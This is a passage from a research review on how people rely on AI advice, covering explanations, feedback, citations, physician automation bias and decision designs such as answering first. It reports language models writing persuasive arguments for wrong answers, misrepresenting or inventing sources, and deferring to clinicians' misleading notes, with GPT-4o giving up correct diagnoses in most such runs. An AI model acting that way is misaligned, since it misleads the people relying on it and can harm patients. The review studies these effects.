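What people in the comparison group saw may matter more. Haag counted advice as unexplained whether it came as a bare answer or with a confidence score, because there were too few studies to treat them separately. Explanations added 8 to 10 points over a bare answer in the hotel experiment, but nothing over an answer with a confidence score in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The tasks also differed, so the confidence score may not explain the different results, but they fit the idea that an explanation often makes up for a missing confidence score. If so, a small average effect could come from combining experiments without confidence scores, where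 explanations helped, and experiments with them, where they didn't.

### Does feedback make explanations useful?

Berger and colleagues think the averages are so discouraging because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. In the typical study, participants went through 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included that feedback.

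Feedback could plausibly make explanations more useful. Without feedback, someone who sees coloured words in a hotel review can't know whether the model is usually right when it colours the word "luxury". They might have some idea after seeing the correct answers for 50 reviews.

In experiments with explanations but no feedback, assisted people did clearly worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. In experiments with both explanations and feedback, the estimate of their performance relative to that baseline was positive. The two estimates differed by 0.60 (interval 0 to 0.94), and the data favoured a model with such a difference over one without it by a factor of 21. In experiments without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

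This result is correlational. None of the 74 papers assigned feedback to some participants and not to others, so the experiments with feedback may have done better for some other reason. For example, Bansal and colleagues gave feedback but also chose cases on which people and the AI were equally good, which makes it easier for the two together to outperform either alone. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis 12 times, each time allowing for one other feature of the experiments, and the effect was always in the same direction. This supports the result, but it can't rule out the effect of several features acting together or of one that nobody recorded.

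The positive estimate for explanations with feedback is based on only 24 results, and its interval includes zero. It compares people using the AI with the better of the person and the AI working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations improved on unexplained advice. In Bansal's experiments, people given explanations and feedback beat that standard, but so did people given a confidence score and feedback.

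Evidence from within individual experiments is limited to three studies that published their data case by case. In these, people agreed more with a better AI over time when the screen gave them useful signals to learn from, but not otherwise.

A recent experiment shows how explanations might defeat their own purpose. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge, without feedback, whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone got a model's advice, and about half also saw SHAP explanations. Because the model was 98% accurate, the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it would make noticeable mistakes.

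People who saw explanations found the model more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the outcome, and people with these two attitudes were more likely to give up a right answer for the model's wrong one. After the researchers adjusted for these two attitudes, people who found the model more transparent were less likely to make this mistake. These opposing associations could cancel out, which could explain why so many experiments find an average effect near zero. But the experiment can't establish that the attitudes caused the behaviour, because the researchers assigned only the explanations at random and measured the attitudes with a questionnaire after the task.

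### Could participants have found the right answer?

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can't call participants' decisions biased unless the participants had enough information to work out the best decision.

They illustrate this with an imagined experiment in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is delayed or pass up one that is on time. A model predicts whether each flight will be delayed, and the researchers say it is 80% accurate. They don't say how common delays are.

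A participant who knows only that the model is 80% accurate can't tell whether to book when it predicts a delay, because the answer also depends on how often flights are delayed. Suppose the model is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a prediction of delay is right 80% of the time, and the participant shouldn't book. If only one flight in ten is delayed, then out of 100 flights the model correctly flags 8 as delayed and wrongly flags 18. A prediction of delay is then right only 31% of the time, and the participant should book.

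In the imagined experiment, participants also see the model's "confidence in its prediction", but nobody tells them exactly what that means. The researchers find that participants who see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues would fix the design by telling participants that the confidence score is the chance that this particular prediction is right.

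The paper examined 46 studies published from 2018 to 2021 to see how common the problem is. In 39, researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to find the best answer, and 3 of those did so only for some groups. Another 4 didn't report enough detail to tell. Researchers consistently judged answers by the rule that determined participants' pay in only 7 of the 39. Some researchers told participants how accurate the model had been in earlier tests, but then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

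In the hotel experiment, people who saw only the model's answer scored 61.9%. Nobody had told them that the model was very good, so their score does not necessarily reflect stubborn distrust. When the researchers added this information, accuracy rose by nearly 13 points.

One reply is that people in real jobs don't get a full description of the problem either. A radiologist knows roughly how common torn menisci are without reading it on the screen. Hullman and colleagues answer that an experiment which relies on such knowledge also tests whether participants' beliefs happen to match the researchers' data, so a participant whose beliefs are reasonable but different will look biased. They suggest asking participants for their own answer first and then judging how well they choose between that answer and the AI's, as Guo and colleagues do.

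Feedback is another partial remedy because it lets people learn how often the model is right. But they learn only a little from each case, so they need many more than the usual 30.

The objection applies to claims about why people fail, and much less to the measured effects. Hullman and colleagues accept that if a randomly chosen group gets explanations and does better, the explanations caused the improvement, whatever participants knew. Haag's estimate of 0.09 is an average of such comparisons. It doesn't show that people would gain just as little from explanations if they knew more about the model and the task.

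In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned the right answer after every case. When judging reviews, they also saw confidence scores that the researchers had adjusted to match how often the AI was right. Explanations still added nothing, so a lack of information can't be the only reason for the disappointing results.

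## Explanations and citations written by language models

For the law school questions in Bansal's experiments, a researcher had to invent the arguments for wrong answers by hand. A language model can now write such an argument in seconds. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, needed explanations for both right and wrong answers to factual questions. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and separately why the wrong answer was correct, and got a fluent paragraph each time.

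LIME and SHAP describe what a prediction depends on. A language model's written explanation may reveal little about how the model reached its answer, and mostly gives reasons to believe the answer. Those reasons are closer to the evidence a person needs to judge it, but the model also gives reasons to believe its wrong answers. It can also cite sources, and the person can ask it questions.

### Reasons for right and wrong answers

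Kim and colleagues gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong. Each question came with a response from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time, though participants didn't know this.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
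|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Three clickable sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. People given only explanations answered correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than people given only sources when the model was right, and 14.6 points less often when it was wrong. At those rates, explanations lead to more correct answers overall only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. A designer with a very accurate model might therefore prefer explanations, even though people would catch fewer of its errors.

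More persuasive explanations don't seem to improve people's decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Participants saw a prediction by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but much of the increase seems to have come from following wrong predictions. They followed it no more often with extremely persuasive explanations than with neutral ones, perhaps because the exaggeration put them off.

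These participants learned the right answer after every case, which Berger and colleagues had hoped would make explanations useful. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also found that feedback has limits. In its experiments on science questions, people became harder to persuade after seeing an assistant make mistakes. But after the assistant had given four wrong answers in a row, they still changed their minds to agree with it 61% of the time.

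*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with a much better result. People saw a model's prediction while answering LSAT questions, and some also saw reasons written by a language model.

| Help with the LSAT questions | Agreed when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
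| Predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

These figures imply that the model was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw its reasons did much better than the model, while people who saw only its prediction did worse. Perhaps readers could check the reasons against the text, since an LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument. That can't fully account for the result, because short arguments written by people didn't help in Bansal's experiments on the same kind of question. A model's argument for a wrong answer may also contain flaws that a human writer would avoid.

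### Contradictions and follow-up questions

Of the 12 ChatGPT explanations for wrong answers that Kim and colleagues used, 3 contradicted themselves. In one, ChatGPT wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent.

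People noticed some of the contradictions, but about seven times in ten they still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. The comparison depends on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways. Contradictions are also a clue that could disappear as models write more consistently, even if their answers don't improve as much.

A designer can instead ask the model to argue both sides. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with 125 high school graduates, who judged a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and half of the answers were wrong.

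| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that one-sided arguments and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Seeing the full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with both the full reasoning and two-sided arguments. The two-sided arguments reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. Bansal's two-sided explanations didn't improve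 accuracy either.

People can also ask the model follow-up questions. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 of 48 cases, and in 9 of those the person ended up agreeing with it. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong, and had the participants try the same questions again.

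The second attempt produced the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. People's confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, though repetition by the same model is weak confirmation. Checking sources seems to have been more useful. Over both attempts, people reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One person had accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until they saw from the sources that ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong.

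### Physicians and citations

The August 2026 study by Chanda and colleagues shows in detail how experts respond to citations. Its software, CORA, answers multiple-choice questions about skin disease in four steps:

1. It searches a collection of medical guidelines and a dermatology textbook for relevant passages.
2. A language model judges whether the passages contain enough information. If they don't, the software changes the search and tries again, up to twice.
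3. The ten best passages go to Llama-4 Scout, a model with downloadable weights.
4. That model picks an answer and lists the passages it used.

The 46 physicians came from 21 countries and answered 16 questions each, making 736 decisions. They first answered each question unaided, then rated whether each passage CORA cited supported CORA's answer, and then gave their final answer. The cited passages had relevant sentences highlighted.

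The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. CORA was wrong in 17 of those 23 cases, and in the other six it agreed with the physician's original, right answer.

How physicians responded to disagreement depended strongly on what they thought of the citations:

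| Physician's rating of the citations | Only CORA right: switched to its answer | Only the physician right: kept own answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians had good reason to pay attention to the citations. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right on 92.9% of those where a majority saw support for its answer and on 65.8% of the rest. But when a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases.

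The physicians in the bottom row also rejected most of CORA's right answers, so the 92% alone does not show good judgement. In that row's 75 disagreements, CORA was right 50 times and the physicians' final answers were right 40 times. In the 144 disagreements where physicians saw support, CORA was right 121 times and the physicians 101 times. They would have done better in both groups by always following CORA. Telling them to distrust answers without good citations would therefore not have raised their average accuracy, though it might still be worthwhile if harmful switches are much worse than missed corrections.

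### Why perceived support may not be the cause

Chanda and colleagues did not randomize which answers seemed to have support. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so the ratings may partly reflect what they already thought of that answer. A physician who had guessed, and then found CORA's answer convincing for reasons other than the passage, might both switch to it and rate the passage as supportive.

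The questions also differed, and wrong answers that a textbook seems to support may be more common on difficult questions, where physicians are less sure of their own answers. The study therefore can't show that physicians would have kept those 15 right answers if CORA had displayed no citations.

The numbers are also small, as CORA alone was wrong in only 48 cases. The 95% interval for the rate of keeping a right answer runs from 17% to 53% with perceived support and from 79% to 100% without it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

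Researchers could test whether citations cause the harm by showing physicians the same wrong answer and randomly assigning what accompanies it. Each physician would see a passage that seems to support the answer, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage. Chanda and colleagues recommend such an experiment. Their study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, and none that took a second look without CORA, so it can't show how much of the 11.8-point gain came from the citations.

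Kim and colleagues did assign sources at random, and found that showing sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers. The sources may explain the difference in results. Kim and colleagues used accurate web pages that often contradicted Theta's wrong answers, while CORA had drawn its wrong answers from the passages it cited. Such a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct.

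### Whether citations make advice checkable

A citation lets someone check an answer only if the source exists, the person reads it, and it settles the question. Often at least one of these conditions fails. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that chatbots sometimes misrepresent their sources or invent them.

Most people don't open the sources. In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that users of several chatbots were mostly satisfied with the answers and hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of references. ChatGPT's users were the most active, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%.

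Sources can affect people who don't open them. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some participants wrote that just seeing links made an answer more credible.

When Theta was wrong, people who had clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Reading the sources may have helped, or the people who clicked may simply have been more careful. Most of them still answered incorrectly, although the source they opened was probably accurate.

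Showing people the evidence for a model's claims may not make them rely on its answers less. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that matches each claim in a model's answer with evidence from research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with the tool, but they didn't rely on its answers significantly less. With so few people, the test could have missed a modest effect.

Chanda's physicians had much better conditions for checking than ordinary users, because they had to rate every passage and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. They still often judged that passages supported wrong answers, and their agreement about individual passages was low to moderate. Citations can make simple facts easy to check, but with a diagnosis the reader often has to make another judgement. A sentence that gives Einstein's birthplace settles where he was born, but a textbook passage about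 a skin disease may leave open whether a particular patient has it.

### Wrong advice to trained physicians

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Its 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual resources. Half of the physicians got recommendations without errors, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

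Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

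Because the researchers assigned the errors at random, this trial can show that the quality of the advice caused the difference, which Chanda's study can't do for citations. But it had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. Since everyone had taken the course, the trial also can't show whether the course helped.

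*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 72 trained physicians. All of them got advice with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings were averages from three models of different families. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (1.4 to 13.9). Because they saw the benchmark figure and the ratings together, the trial can't show which of them helped.

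Medical experience may offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study by Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. Explanations written by a language model improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians stayed about as accurate when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. The physicians also deferred more if they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view.

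*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained significant errors.

Most of this evidence comes from written cases, but *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. Researchers looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, and a classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but a physician could adopt a few wrong suggestions without changing the notes enough for a classifier to detect.

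### When the model follows the physician

The comparisons of person and model so far assume that the model isn't given the person's view before it answers. But in a conversation, a physician may type in a suspected diagnosis before asking for the model's answer.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured how clinician input affected eight models on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Most of the models were tested at several reasoning settings, which made 21 versions in all. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then got the same case with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis.

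Notes from an expert, which included the correct diagnosis, made the models list that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often, though part of this gain may come from copying the notes. Notes that missed the correct diagnosis made the models list it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed at its highest reasoning setting.

The misleading notes also included harmful next steps. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times, and 77.8% of the steps that experts considered potentially fatal appeared in GPT-4o's recommendations at least once. The researchers had scripted these notes, but in a separate dataset of interactions between clinicians and GPT-4o, the model's diagnoses also overlapped more with the clinician's after it was given the clinician's reasoning. The two lists shared at least three diagnoses in 8.3% of runs before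 and 79.4% afterwards.

This copying makes agreement between physician and model much less informative. In the earlier example of a rare disease, a physician and a model each flagged 70% of sick patients and 1% of healthy ones, and two independent flags meant an 83.1% chance of disease. Suppose the physician now enters the suspicion first, and half the time the model just repeats it. Out of a million people, 1,000 are sick:

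- The physician flags 700 of the sick patients. The model agrees on 85% of them, or 595.
- The physician flags 9,990 healthy people. The model agrees on 50.5% of them, or about 5,045.

Now only 595 of the 5,640 people with two flags are sick, or 10.5%. The physician's flag alone meant a 6.5% chance of disease, so the model's agreement adds little. A physician who still treats that agreement as an independent opinion will be far too confident.

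Lopez and colleagues also gave the models arguments against their diagnoses. GPT-4o gave up a correct diagnosis in 97.0% of runs when given a plausible argument for a wrong one, and it gave up a wrong diagnosis in every run when given the argument for the right one, so its agreement is almost no evidence that a physician is right. GPT-5 with reasoning on gave up a correct diagnosis in only 5.6% to 7.3% of runs, but it accepted a valid correction in only 26.3% to 27.5%. A physician might have trouble getting such a model to take into account a fact it lacked, such as an earlier operation.

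In tests on three models, adding a sentence saying that the clinician was not confident recovered the accuracy lost to misleading notes and kept the benefit of expert ones. Lopez and colleagues also suggest that clinicians get the model's list before entering their own reasoning, at least with models that tend to agree. Even then, the two judgements may not be fully independent, because a physician who suspects a disease may record the symptoms that fit it and leave out others.

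## Changing when and how the person meets the advice

Lopez and colleagues want to keep the physician's view from influencing the model's output. The model's output may also influence the physician, because people who see a number before making an estimate tend to end up close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One remedy is to show people the advice only after they have answered. A hospital could also delay the advice, show it only on request, or send disagreements to a second doctor. These changes don't require a better model, but most take extra time or effort, and some lead people to miss good advice.

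### Answering before seeing the advice

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested the remedy on 531 people recruited online. Participants read short profiles of 40 offenders from Pennsylvania, estimated each offender's chance of being rearrested within three years, and predicted whether it had happened. They judged the first 14 without a model's help and learned the outcome each time. For the next 25, they received a statistical model's risk estimate but were not told the outcomes. About half saw the estimate together with the profile. The others answered before seeing it and could then revise their answers.

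Whether people saw the advice at once or gave their own answer first made no difference to their accuracy, which was 57.4% and 57.6% respectively. The model was right about 66% of the time. People who answered first ended up closer to the model's risk estimates, differing from them by an average of 13.3 percentage points rather than 16.1, the opposite of what anchoring would predict. Answering twice raised the time for the whole task from 11.4 to 14.9 minutes.

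People who answered before seeing the advice then moved their risk estimates 37% of the way towards the model's on average, but they changed only 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions. They saw only the model's percentage, and many didn't convert percentages into predictions consistently. When people put the risk below 50%, they still predicted an arrest about a quarter of the time. Guo and colleagues add that the best achievable scores differed between the two groups, so equal accuracy doesn't show that the two orders work equally well.

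Experts did show anchoring. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the X-ray, and eight had to record their own diagnoses first. The AI put a red triangle beside any finding to which it gave at least 60% confidence, which made it possible to measure the effect of the triangle:

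| AI's confidence in the finding | Advice at once: radiologist reported it | Own answer first: radiologist reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 55% to 59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| 60% to 65% (triangle) | 48% | 40% |

Findings just above and just below the threshold should look very similar on the X-rays. The larger jump among radiologists who saw the advice right away therefore suggests that many of them were responding to the triangle.

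Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice hardly used it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. On the findings with the clearest right answers, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw the advice at once. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time and the others 96%. Since the AI was right on 94% of all findings, the small loss when it was right outweighed the gain when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others, but 19 people are far too few to establish that difference. Both groups spent a little over three minutes per image, so answering first took no measurable extra time. Radiologists who answered first did find the AI less useful.

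### A language model as first or second opinion

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work as a diagnostic partner. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. One group entered each case, read the model's diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then answered. The other group answered first with the help of ordinary medical references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps.

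| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Advice helped in both orders. The two orders differed by 3 points (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). They also took 57 seconds less per case, which was not statistically significant. When six people who ignored some instructions were left out, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

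The 75% is the average score on the first answers from the group that got the AI's opinion second, so their improvement to 82% includes whatever they gained from looking at the case again. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12, about 8% of the total.

The second opinion wasn't very independent either. The system had instructions to disregard the physician's answers in its own analysis, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A designer could avoid this by sending the model only the case and adding the physician's answers after the model's analysis.

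### Making people think before they accept

Answering first is one of several cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgement so that people think harder. Medicine already used the idea when Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on advice from an AI. They analysed the answers of 199 people, who looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and explained its suggestions.

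Some people saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the advice, answer before they saw it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The results for identifying the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all photos | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
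| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance but didn't raise overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, which offset most of their gain when the AI was wrong. Even with forcing, people did far worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked least.

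The researchers worried that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. It did for the complete answer, which also required the best replacement, but few people got the complete answer right when the AI was wrong. For identifying the ingredient, the benefit was similar for people who enjoy hard thinking (from 8% to 29%) and those who don't (from 9% to 26%).

The 2021 results combine the three designs, but Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested advice on request separately in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Eighty people judged whether pairs of photos showed the same man. An AI that was right 92.5% of the time gave its answer immediately for half of the pairs and only when the person pressed a key for the other half.

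People asked for advice on 26.5% of the pairs where they had the choice, and their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. When they asked, they followed the advice more often than when it appeared unasked, presumably because they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but made more mistakes on pairs where the advice would have been right. Choosing when to ask therefore didn't help them tell good advice from bad.

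In another experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could request a score for how similar the faces were. They requested it for 12.6% of the pairs, and on those pairs they followed the AI less than usual. They seem to have asked for the score when they already doubted the answer, and the score rarely persuaded them, even when the AI was right.

### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is a choice, not an unavoidable bias. A person can accept the advice, check it, or solve the problem alone, and will tend to pick whichever option offers the most benefit for the effort.

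A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *V* be what a right answer is worth to the person, *p* the chance that the AI is right, and *c* the cost of checking, and suppose that checking always leads to the right answer. Accepting the advice is worth *pV* on average and checking it is worth *V* − *c*, so checking pays when

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *V*

If a right answer earns $1 and the AI is right 80% of the time, checking is worthwhile only if the person values the effort at less than 20 cents. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 5 cents. A sensible person will therefore check a better AI less often and miss a larger share of the errors it still makes.

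The maze experiments described earlier support the part about effort, since people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the benefit. In a study with 114 people, a larger payment for right answers reduced over-reliance. In another with 76, people put a higher money value on explanations when they were easier to use and when the mazes were harder.

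This account could explain why explanations helped so little with the law school questions in Bansal's experiments, where checking an argument took about as much effort as answering the question. It could also explain why a forced delay works, since someone who has to wait 30 seconds anyway loses less time by thinking about the problem.

In the veterinary study, when the AI flagged a finding that wasn't urgent, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the advice at once and 65% of the time if they gave their own answer first. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%, so the order hardly mattered. Perhaps the radiologists looked more carefully when a mistake could kill the animal. But Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

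When a radiologist spends time checking a model's advice, the patient benefits most, by avoiding a wrong operation. Skipping the check may seem reasonable to a radiologist with a long queue, but it could be bad for patients. More time per scan might change that choice more than a better explanation would.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Another approach is to stop telling people what the model would choose. Prediction sets do this partially by listing several answers. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed going further, with software that gives evidence for and against whichever options the person is considering, without recommending any.

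Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested a related idea in 2022, in three experiments on choices about food. People who got a recommendation with an explanation made better decisions, but they learned nothing they could use later without help. This was true whether they saw the recommendation and explanation before or after making their own choice. People who got only the explanation had to work out the answer themselves. They also made better decisions than people without help, and unlike those who got the recommendation, they learned from the experience.

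Leaving out the recommendation can lead to much worse decisions when the model is far better than the person. In Lai and Tan's hotel experiment, explanations shown without the model's answer barely helped. A person who can't interpret the evidence gets almost no benefit from the model's good advice.

The system in the diagnosis trial combined the two approaches. It gave its own diagnoses and could also show a table listing each candidate diagnosis, who had suggested it (the physician, the AI or both), and the evidence for and against it. Everett and colleagues credit the gains to this kind of design, because an earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot had found no significant improvement. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, and the later trial had no group assigned to use the AI without the table.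 The system also failed to produce the table in 10% of the cases where it gave the second opinion.

### Acting only on disagreement

If the person and the model agree, showing the advice is unlikely to change the decision. In their last experiment, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people judge each pair of faces alone and showed them the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. The same people judged other pairs with advice at once. The reported shares of each kind of decision give these results:

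| | Advice at once | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, when the AI was right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong, when the AI was wrong | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| Correct overall | 92.3% | 93.2% |

The differences in the first two rows are statistically significant, but the overall difference isn't. People made better use of right advice when they saw it only after their first answer disagreed with the AI's, though they still kept 41% of the wrong answers that it contradicted. They did worse when the AI was wrong, mostly because their own first answer was also wrong on about a quarter of those pairs, so the software showed no advice and they never looked again.

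Kokje and colleagues also report that people followed advice less often when it appeared only after their answer disagreed with the model's. This is expected, because such advice always contradicts them, while advice shown from the start often matches what they would have answered without it.

Berger and colleagues' *Beyond AI advice* describes a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing the AI's advice, and that person's answer is final.

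Suppose each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. The final answer is then right with probability

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With *h* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.8, this gives 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%, which is better than either alone. The second person has to judge 38% of the cases.

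Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure on the ten datasets mentioned earlier by combining answers that people had already given without advice. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice. It did worse in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where a second person is barely more accurate than chance and so helps little.

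| After a disagreement | Advised person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: chose its answer | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected its answer | 80% | 47% |

People who receive advice mostly keep their first answer. The second person has no first answer to defend, but tends to make the same mistakes as the AI. The procedure was therefore about 10 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. A hospital that keeps people involved mainly to catch the AI's rare errors might prefer ordinary advice.

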